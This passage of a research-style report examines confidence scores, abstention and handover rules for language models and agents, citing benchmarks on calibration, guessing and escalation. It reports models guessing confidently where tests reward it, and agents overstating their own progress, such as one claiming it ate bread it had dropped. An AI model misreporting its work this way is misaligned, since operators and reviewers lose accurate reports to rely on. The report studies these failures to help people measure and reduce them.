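To estimate *h*, an operator needs records of people's decisions on a representative set of cases, and the correct answer for each case. Many companies have the decisions but not the correct answers. The records also go out of date as staff leave, learn or get busier. Once the system is running, people no longer see the cases the model keeps, so the operator stops learning how well people would have done on those cases.

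Deferral also conflicts with a strict limit on the model's own errors. The fourth claim in the table stays with the model, which has a 40% chance of being wrong, because the available person is worse. This lowers the total number of errors but raises the selective risk. An operator who has promised 99.9% accuracy on automated decisions can't leave that claim with the model, and would need a better-qualified person or more information about the claim.

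## Experiments on whether language models know when they are wrong

Every rule in the previous section needs a confidence score. A machine that reads numerals on cheques can produce one directly, because it chooses from a short list of characters and can give each a probability. A language model writes free text and can word one answer in many ways, so engineers have to construct a score, which they do in five main ways.

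### How each confidence score works

The score that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model already calculates to generate its text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it calculates a probability for every candidate token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68. Long answers get low products whether or not they are right, so engineers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.88 here. Some providers don't disclose the probabilities. The usual failure is that the score mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may always give the same date but split its probability between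 "3 May" and "May 3rd".

An operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, but the numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems from six AI companies, found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) were rated 80 or more. A provisional rescoring, which left fewer wrong answers, lowered that share to about 50%.

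A third score is agreement across repeated samples. Engineers put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping answers that mean the same, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. In its simplest form it is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, while a split of seven, two and one gives 0.80. The score takes five or ten times as much computation as a single answer, and it misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

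In self-verification, engineers show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. Phalod (2026) scores the answer in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* by dividing the probability that the next word is "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This requires one short extra pass through the model. The method can fail when a wrong answer comes from a misconception, because the same model checks the answer. For some models, the result also depends on how the question is worded.

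A probe reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) average the activations of one layer over all the tokens in an answer, then train a small classifier to predict from that average whether the answer is right. A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals. Subramani and colleagues rated the decisions that each confidence score leads to on a scale from 0 to 1. With thresholds above two-thirds, raw token probability got 0.54 on multiple-choice exam questions, recalibrated token probability 0.74 and the best probe 0.80. On summaries of scientific papers, all three got 0.92.

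Confidence measures that take more computation are not always much better. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide which maths problems to pass to a stronger one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement across five answers scored 0.78, while the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 with about a fifth of the computation. Untrained measures that used only the question, before the model answered, scored at most 0.57.

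### What post-training does to the scores

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced self-verification scores of this kind in 2022 and found that large models could often distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Before post-training, the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse afterwards.

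Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traced this effect through four families of open models whose developers published a copy from each training stage. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by about 9 percentage points between the stage where models learn to imitate example answers and the stage where they are trained on people's preferences.

Rescaling the scores can often correct this overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that their post-trained models looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single number. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the rescaled token probabilities of GPT-4o, also a post-trained model, closely tracked its error rate.

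Damage to the ranking is more serious, and *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some. Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions more accurately, with no reward for abstaining. Accuracy rose in every setting, by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Ranking quality mostly changed little for the two Qwen models, but for Llama-3.1-8B, token probability, self-verification and semantic entropy often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to each trained model. An operator who switches to an updated model therefore can't assume that the old score still works, even if the new model is more accurate.

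### Why models answer when they are unsure

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute confident errors partly to the first stage of training, when a model learns from text that includes facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the data contain no mistakes.

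Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who use these scores to choose between models will tend to pick ones that guess.

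Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), then answering with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when *p* > *t*, which is Chow's rule applied to an exam. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is more than 90%.

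*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version that the same team published in *Nature*, tested the argument on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The team also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score. It also did better when the stated penalty was zero, but for that case the team had changed it to pick the better of the two answers, so the result is weak evidence about abstaining.

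All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, though not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, each model scored below zero, which is what it would have scored by never answering. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that more than 10% of the answers given were wrong, even though the models were instructed to answer only when they were more than 90% confident.

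The experiment shows that accuracy scores can penalise a useful safeguard. It doesn't show that such scores caused the guessing. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. The experiment also doesn't establish whether these models lacked a usable confidence score or had one and didn't use it.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) favours the second explanation. As the stated penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed steady and ranked answers about as well as before, so a worse confidence signal can't explain their failure to abstain. Moon found an even weaker response in small open models, where raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than 1 percentage point. Adding a line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that rate from 20% to 91%. Even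 when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was right, they barely took the threshold into account.

How readily a model abstains also has no particular connection to the operator's costs. With no instruction about thresholds, GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was 77%. The insurer described earlier, for whom an error costs 20 times as much as a review, needs 95% confidence to automate a decision. The insurer should get the confidence score from the model and apply the threshold in separate software.

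### How often models guess on AA-Omniscience

Similarly capable models differ widely in how much they guess on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. This is plausible if guessing depends partly on how developers train their models. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right. The remaining questions in that group are those on which the model abstained or gave a partly right answer.

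In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm also reported rates at maximum effort of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that month and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI, where Kalai works, published the argument against rewarding guesses, and its model guessed most often of the four.

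An operator can't read selective risk off this rate, because the denominator of selective risk is the number of answers given. If *a* is the share of all questions that the model gets right and *h* is the hallucination rate, then

selective risk = *h*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *h*(1 − *a*))

If partly right answers count as abstentions, a model with a hallucination rate of 59% would have a selective risk of 28% if it got 60% of questions right, and 3% if it got 95% right. A very weak model can have a very low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing. In an earlier 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

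Selective risk, the share of a model's given answers that are wrong, can be estimated using the firm's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, a selective risk of about 7%. Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, got about 65% right and 17% wrong, a selective risk of about 21%. Opus got more questions right, but an operator who used every answer it gave would see about three times the error rate they would with Gemini.

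Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% does not imply a very low selective risk either. It was not among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46. This means it got at most about 48% of the questions right, and its selective risk was at least about 4%.

These figures are a large improvement on those from April 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but third on net score, at 20. Those two scores imply that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, which gives a selective risk of 39%. The October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so the newer models achieved their lower error rates on a harder test.

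Each of these results is a single point on a risk-coverage curve, at the model's existing level of caution. An operator could add a threshold and accept only some of Carbon's answers, but the test does not measure how much that would lower the 7%.

### Training a model to abstain, compared with setting a threshold

Developers can train a model to abstain instead of filtering its answers afterwards. A fair comparison of the two approaches has to use the same coverage, or share of questions answered, for both. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also gets fewer than 5% of them right. The second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

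Zhang and colleagues tested three methods of abstention training against a confidence threshold. R-Tuning teaches a model to decline questions like those it failed before. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. For each trained model, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on a comparison model so that both models answered the same share of questions. The table shows the results with a probe as the confidence score, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions.

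| Abstention training | Its selective risk | Threshold on the original model | Threshold on a model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL beat a threshold on the original model mostly because it had learned to answer better. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, then withholds 200 answers, of which 150 would have been wrong. It has 150 errors left in 800 answers, a selective risk of 19%. Training can lower that figure by teaching the model to choose more accurately which answers to withhold, or to answer more of the remaining questions correctly. TruthRL chose what to withhold about as well as a threshold on semantic entropy did. On average, 84.3% of the questions it abstained on were ones the original model had got wrong, compared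 with 84.6% for the threshold.

A developer can get that improvement by training for accuracy alone and then adding a threshold. This combination beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where it led by 5 points. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models.

The threshold has a clearer advantage in control, because an operator can change it instantly, whereas a trained model has one built-in level of caution. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. This matters for the argument about scoring, because a reward that doesn't punish abstaining can produce a model that abstains, but changing the size of the reward gave little control over how often it abstained.

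Training a model to abstain can also make it worse at solving problems. Yang and colleagues trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger system. Models trained on labels alone kept, on average, only about a third of their ability in maths and a fifth in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, preserved both abilities. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 0.80 on maths, slightly above the 0.78 from comparing five answers, and used about 151 tokens per problem to decide.

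### Mistakes that models repeat

Agreement across samples can reveal a model's mistakes only if they vary from one try to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they vary. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants and had 18 models answer every question six times.

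| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all four tries at all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The last column falls quickly because one failure in 16 tries is enough to fail a family. The second and third columns matter more for confidence scores. Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, is wrong on 31% of single tries but fails all four tries on only 16% of questions, so about half its errors are on questions it sometimes gets right. Asking the model the same question several times could expose many of those errors. GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong on 2.2% of single tries and fails all four on 2.1% of questions, so nearly all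 its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time.

A model that repeatedly fails the same question may give different wrong answers, such as counting six mugs on one try and seven on the next, and the disagreement would still reveal its uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues don't report how often that happens. But their results suggest that checking whether a model's answers agree is a weaker safeguard for the best models than for poor ones, because the best models make few of the erratic mistakes that this check can catch.

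Asking a second model may not solve the problem either, because models tend to fail on the same variants. In families where at least three models failed, an average of 61% of the failures fell on the same variant, compared with 43% if each model had failed on a variant at random. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same spatial question. Choosing what to escalate by task type doesn't help much, because failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the other three. An operator who escalated every counting task would give up many correct answers and still miss errors in other tasks.

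The wording of the answers gave little warning of errors. The models declined to commit themselves in only 4% of wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether hedging would work as a confidence score.

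The researchers kept only questions on which at least one of several leading models had failed, and discarded those that people found hard, so the error rates are not estimates for ordinary work. Even so, a single person working without aids got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower share than the top models got right on the whole set.

### Which error targets the scores can meet

In Phalod's study of small models, Qwen-7B got 60% right on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. With a limit of 10% errors, it could answer only 0.9% of the questions using average token probability as the score, compared with 46.3% using self-verification.

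That comparison makes self-verification look better than it is, because average token probability is a very poor score for multiple-choice answers. Summing the log probabilities instead of averaging them gave 33.4% coverage at the same limit, without a second pass. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, self-verification lowered the error rate at 80% coverage from 44% to 40%, but its coverage at 10% errors stayed below 0.5%, compared with 11.8% for the summed score. For one very small model, TinyLlama, self-verification ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

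Few studies of stronger models report results under strict error limits. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) measured accuracy on the share of answers each model was most confident about. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on sorting requests to a voice assistant and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) set thresholds on separate data, as an operator would have to, aiming for 5% errors. Jev, the commercial model in that study, sorted customer queries by purpose and made a more varied set of decisions.

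| Model and task | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, test questions | 30% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4, same questions | 30% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, same questions | 30% | 44.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna, assistant requests in English | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, sentence pairs in English | 50% | 8% |
| Jev, customer queries | 93% | 4.9% |
| Jev, varied decisions | 17% | 5.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 answered 85% of the questions correctly overall, but only 11% of the tenth it was most confident about. An operator who automated only those most confident answers would have automated mostly errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy did not rise with its confidence, so passing its less confident answers to people would not have made the rest more accurate. Operators therefore need to test whether confidence predicts accuracy in the model they plan to use.

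They also have to test it on their own mixture of cases. At the same coverage, GPT-6 Luna's error rate on assistant requests was zero in English but as much as 9% in Albanian. On the sentence pairs, no threshold brought its error rate down to 5% in any of 15 languages. Moon found a similar problem after setting a threshold on one collection of trivia questions and applying it to another. At a required confidence of 75%, the transferred threshold did worse than telling the models that they could abstain.

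An error limit of 10% is achievable for many tasks that a model already does fairly well. A limit of 5% is realistic for sorting routine requests, where Jev decided 93% of the cases itself, but the evidence for this is weak. The upper bound on Jev's error rate was 6.6%, so the test did not establish that Jev met the 5% limit.

GPT-6 Luna's result on English requests is the only one in the table that meets the 1% error limit. Observing no errors is promising, but an operator would still have to certify the limit on its own cases. Sonnet 4.6 comes close, but only by escalating 70% of the questions. None of these studies reports an operating point at 0.1%, the standard that the argument about nines started with.

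Better ranking alone may not close that gap. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, found that a 32-billion-parameter model ranked right answers above wrong ones about 90% of the time on the rarest diseases, yet no threshold was safe to use. One obstacle can be a shortage of right answers. To reach an accuracy of τ at coverage *c*, a model has to be right on at least τ × *c* of all cases. A model that diagnoses 5% of cases correctly can't be 90% accurate on a tenth of them, however well it ranks its answers.

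The more accurate the model, the smaller the share of its mistakes that the confidence score has to catch. Suppose an operator wants to automate 80% of cases with 0.1% errors. If the model is wrong on 7% of all cases, the score has to place about 99% of the mistakes in the least confident fifth of cases. If the model is wrong on 1%, the score has to place 92% of them there. Both are hard to achieve, and the repeated failures of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the mistakes that remain in a very accurate model may be the hardest to detect. Current confidence scores can support a 1% error target on narrow, routine work if the operator certifies the threshold on that work, but there is no evidence that they can support a 0.1% target.

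## Experiments on AI agents that must finish a task or hand it over

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search function, a code editor or a payments system. Suppose the insurer asks an agent to settle a whole claim. The agent reads the file, checks the policy, requests a repair estimate, writes to the claimant and pays. The confidence scores described so far each apply to one answer, but the agent settles the claim correctly only if every step goes right. If it misreads the policy, the later steps will be wrong however well it carries them out.

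Some steps also can't be undone. A mistake in a draft letter does no harm until somebody sends it, but it is too late to hand over a claim once the agent has paid it. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) therefore separate writing text from permission to act in *RADE*. A support agent might draft the explanation of a refund but need a separate check before issuing the refund.

An agent can hand a task over before it starts, midway or after it finishes. Handing over before the start wastes no work, but the agent must base the decision on only the request and whatever it can look up. Midway, it can also use the results of its first steps, though the person may inherit a half-finished task. At the end there is a complete result to judge, but the agent has already used all the computation and taken any irreversible actions.

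Midway handovers are also the hardest to test. When the agent always finishes, an operator can store its results and try any threshold on them later. But a person who steps in midway changes everything that follows, so the operator has to run or simulate each handover rule separately, as Chatrath and colleagues note.

### How well agents predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of success made before, during and after attempts at 100 software-repair tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the code but not run it. Midway, it could see the work so far, and at the end it could see the finished patch.

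After finishing, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. An operator could correct these gaps by rescaling the predictions if they ranked the tasks well. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

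| When the model made its prediction | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Halfway | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After finishing | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After finishing, told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before starting than in an ordinary review of the finished patch, though with only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. None of the rankings was accurate enough to support much automation.

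Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewing model from the difficulty of the task. In one case the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand, because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The instruction lowered GPT's predictions by about the same amount for good and failed patches. Simple rescaling could have done this more cheaply, and it brought GPT's predictions to within about 1 percentage point of its actual success rates. For Claude, the instruction lowered predictions by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on good ones, a difference that would be useful if a larger test confirmed it.

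The models became less confident midway through a task, regardless of whether the work was going well. Claude's average predicted chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded. A rule that handed over whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted many runs that succeeded.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that confidence moved the other way. They asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their ranking of tasks by likely success improved at first but later became worse than at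 the start. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy look for signs of confusion. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than after their first step, and models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

Both coding studies used models that their developers have since replaced, so the gaps may have changed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 100 simulated household tasks, such as finding and eating bread and then lying down. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress. Here all eight models judged the outcome more accurately after finishing than before starting, though they still overestimated how much they had done. This may be because a household failure, such as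 a dropped loaf, can be easier to see than a fault in a code patch.

The models could still misinterpret what they observed. After the simulator made one agent drop its bread, the agent reported progress with 88% confidence, reasoning that it must have eaten the bread because its hand was empty. When an agent wrongly reported progress, it usually became more confident that it would finish the whole task. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points.

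The models' confidence after finishing a task did help to separate their correct reports from their incorrect ones, with scores of 0.69 to 0.86. Those scores aren't comparable with the coding figures, because a model that correctly reported its own failure counted as right. The household tasks also ranged from waving to multi-part chores, and tasks that differ so much in difficulty are easier to rank.

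### Stopping a line of reasoning early

Stopping midway is simplest when the agent has done nothing except write. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied models solving maths problems, where an abandoned attempt costs only computation. Their method works as follows:

1. Let the model solve many problems to the end, and check the answers.
2. Train a small probe on the model's internal activations. At every token of every solution, the probe learns to predict whether the final answer will be right.
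3. Choose *r*, the value of handing over, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If a person would be right 90% of the time and their effort is worth 0.3, then *r* is 0.6.
4. On a new problem, read the probe after each token. If *V*, the estimated chance of a right answer, falls below *r*, stop and hand over.

This amounts to applying Chow's rule at every token. If the estimates are accurate, the method can't do worse than always finishing.

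However, it can stop too soon. Suppose *V* is 0.5, *r* is 0.6, and the next line of working will show for certain whether the approach succeeds. Stopping now is worth 0.6, but waiting one line is worth 0.8, because half the time the model goes on to a right answer worth 1 and half the time it stops for 0.6. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule always does at least as well as a decision made before the start, but it is guaranteed to do so against a decision at a later fixed point only if failing attempts don't recover before then.

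The experiments used two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on competition problems. The table shows each method's accuracy on the tenth of problems it kept.

| Model | Accuracy on all problems | Best method deciding before the start | Best method deciding after 100 tokens | Stopping at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

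On much easier school problems, where both models were right almost 90% of the time, the method reached 99% accuracy on the 10% of attempts it kept. It stopped unsuccessful attempts, on average, in the first half of the solution. When it stopped 90% of attempts, it saved 92% to 95% as much computation as deciding before they began, but only 63% to 86% as much when it stopped 10%.

These are large gains over deciding early, but the comparison doesn't include a check on the finished answer, which would have more information to use. Selective risk on the competition problems was still 9% at best, with nine problems in ten handed over. Like any probe, this one needs access to the model's internals.

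In Shaikh's *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small coding model could pass its unfinished work to a model about five times its size. At equal cost, this gave better results than finishing first and then deciding whether to call the larger model. Shaikh also proves that, under certain assumptions about the evidence, the best threshold for handing over changes as the work proceeds. The experiment used one pair of small models from the same family and no human recipients, so it is weak evidence about handing half-finished work to a person.

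### READY: accepting or escalating finished work

In Chatrath and colleagues' READY framework, the agent finishes its work before any handover. They tested it on 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer it, the agent must find the time of the scan, establish the patient's earlier kidney function, follow the later blood tests, check for dialysis and apply a clinical standard. It then gives a verdict, cites its evidence and states its confidence. If the confidence is below the threshold, the case goes to a clinician.

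The possible verdicts are "yes", "no" and two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. An "indeterminate" verdict counts as an answer rather than an abstention, and it was the right answer for 150 of the 750 cases. There is no point in escalating a well-founded "indeterminate". If the record contains no blood test from before the scan, for example, a clinician would find the same gap. A "yes", however, may need review if the agent has too little confidence in it.

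Chatrath and colleagues expected that sending every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician would waste effort. Instead, it required slightly less review than using confidence alone, at 48.9% of cases compared with 53.0% on average across all systems and targets. The agents' "indeterminate" verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for "yes" and "no". An "indeterminate" verdict is still different from low confidence, but in this test the type of verdict was useful evidence about whether the agent had made a mistake.

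READY sets its reliability target for overall accuracy, which counts the right answers of the agent and the reviewers together. No clinicians reviewed the escalated cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. For each of 16 systems, they chose a threshold on half the cases, aiming for 5 percentage points above the target, and tested it on the other half. A threshold passed if the lower 95% confidence bound on overall accuracy reached the target. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of thresholds passed with the 5-point margin and only 46% without it.

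The table shows results for a target of 76%. The selective risks follow from the published accuracy and review figures.

| System | Accuracy alone | Coverage | Selective risk | Overall accuracy | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 79% | 17% | 84% | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 78% | 18% | 84% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 70% | 16% | 86% | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 61% | 22% | 83% | yes |
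| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 32% | 22% | 86% | yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 89% | 25% | 76% | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0% | – | 90% | yes |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 had the highest coverage and barely reached 76%, but its lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which left few thresholds to choose from. None of these thresholds met the target on the first half of the cases, so the model passed only by escalating every case.

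Even in the best results, with coverage of 79%, the agents got about one in six of the accepted cases wrong. If clinicians are right 90% of the time, they would make fewer mistakes doing all the work themselves. Handing 78% of the cases to Opus 5 would raise the hospital's overall error rate from 10% to 16%. Raising the target to 80% cut Opus 5's coverage to 62%, and at 85% every system had to escalate more than 90% of cases. No threshold made any system's accepted answers as accurate as the reviewers were assumed to be.

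The results also depend heavily on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. If they are right only 80% of the time, the share of cases sent to them, averaged across all targets, rises from 53% to 76%. Reviewers may well do worse on escalated cases than on ordinary ones, as with the insurer's hard claims.

An agent can also reach the right verdict through bad work. About 22% of the runs contained a serious fault in the agent's process. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, Opus 5's coverage at the 76% target fell from 78% to 62%, and coverage for two more Gemini models fell from about 61% to zero.

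### What a task costs when it can fail or come back

Abbas and colleagues propose a formula for the expected cost of a request:

cost = *c*ᵢ + *q*ᵣ*c*ᵣ + *q*ₕ*c*ₕ + Σ *p*ₖ*L*ₖ

Here *c*ᵢ is the cost of the first attempt. A retry happens with probability *q*ᵣ and costs *c*ᵣ, and a human review happens with probability *q*ₕ and costs *c*ₕ. Each kind of failure *k* happens with probability *p*ₖ and does damage *L*ₖ. The paper reports no measurements, so the figures below are invented, using the insurer's earlier costs of $20 for a review and $400 for a wrong decision.

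| Cost per claim | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | $0.05 | $1.00 |
| Retries | 20% × $0.05 = $0.01 | 5% × $1.00 = $0.05 |
| Human review | 30% × $20 = $6.00 | 15% × $20 = $3.00 |
| Wrong decisions | 1% × $400 = $4.00 | 0.5% × $400 = $2.00 |
| Total | $10.06 | $6.05 |

The model that costs 20 times as much to run saves the insurer about $4 a claim, because reviews and mistakes cost far more than computation. If people decided every claim and got 1% of them wrong, the cost would be $24 a claim.

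The terms depend on one another, so an operator can't improve one without affecting the others. Suppose the insurer raises the threshold until people review 25% of the expensive model's claims. The extra review adds $2 to the cost per claim and breaks even only if it removes every remaining mistake, so the insurer should leave the threshold where it is.

Abbas and colleagues leave some harms out of the total cost and limit their probability instead. If an agent might disclose a claimant's medical records, they would have the operator set a maximum probability of disclosure and reject any system that exceeds it, however little the system costs. They also count damage to everyone affected, not just the operator's own losses, because otherwise a system could look efficient only because the people it harms are cheap to compensate. For an irreversible action, a probability limit may require a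 human check every time, even when the agent is confident.

### Unnecessary and missed handovers

An agent can hand over too much or too little, and a plain success rate doesn't distinguish the two. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks with missing information and lets them question a simulated colleague. It measures precision, the share of questions relevant to a real obstacle, and recall, the share of obstacles that the questions resolved. For example, if a task has four obstacles and an agent asks ten questions, four of them relevant, and resolves three obstacles, its precision is 40% and its recall is 75%.

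The benchmark combines precision and recall into a score called Ask-F1, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.52 here. An agent that asks fifty questions per task gets a low score even if it resolves every obstacle. But the score weights precision and recall equally, while for most operators a missed obstacle and a needless question do very different amounts of harm.

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes missed handovers more heavily than unnecessary ones. It uses 400 invented healthcare episodes, of which 130 require a handover. A correct decision to hand over or carry on earns 1 point, an unnecessary handover loses 1 and a missed one loses 5. If *p* is the chance that a case needs a person, handing over scores 2*p* − 1 on average and carrying on scores 1 − 6*p*, so handing over is better when *p* is above 25%. If a missed handover lost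 10 points instead, this threshold would fall to about 15%.

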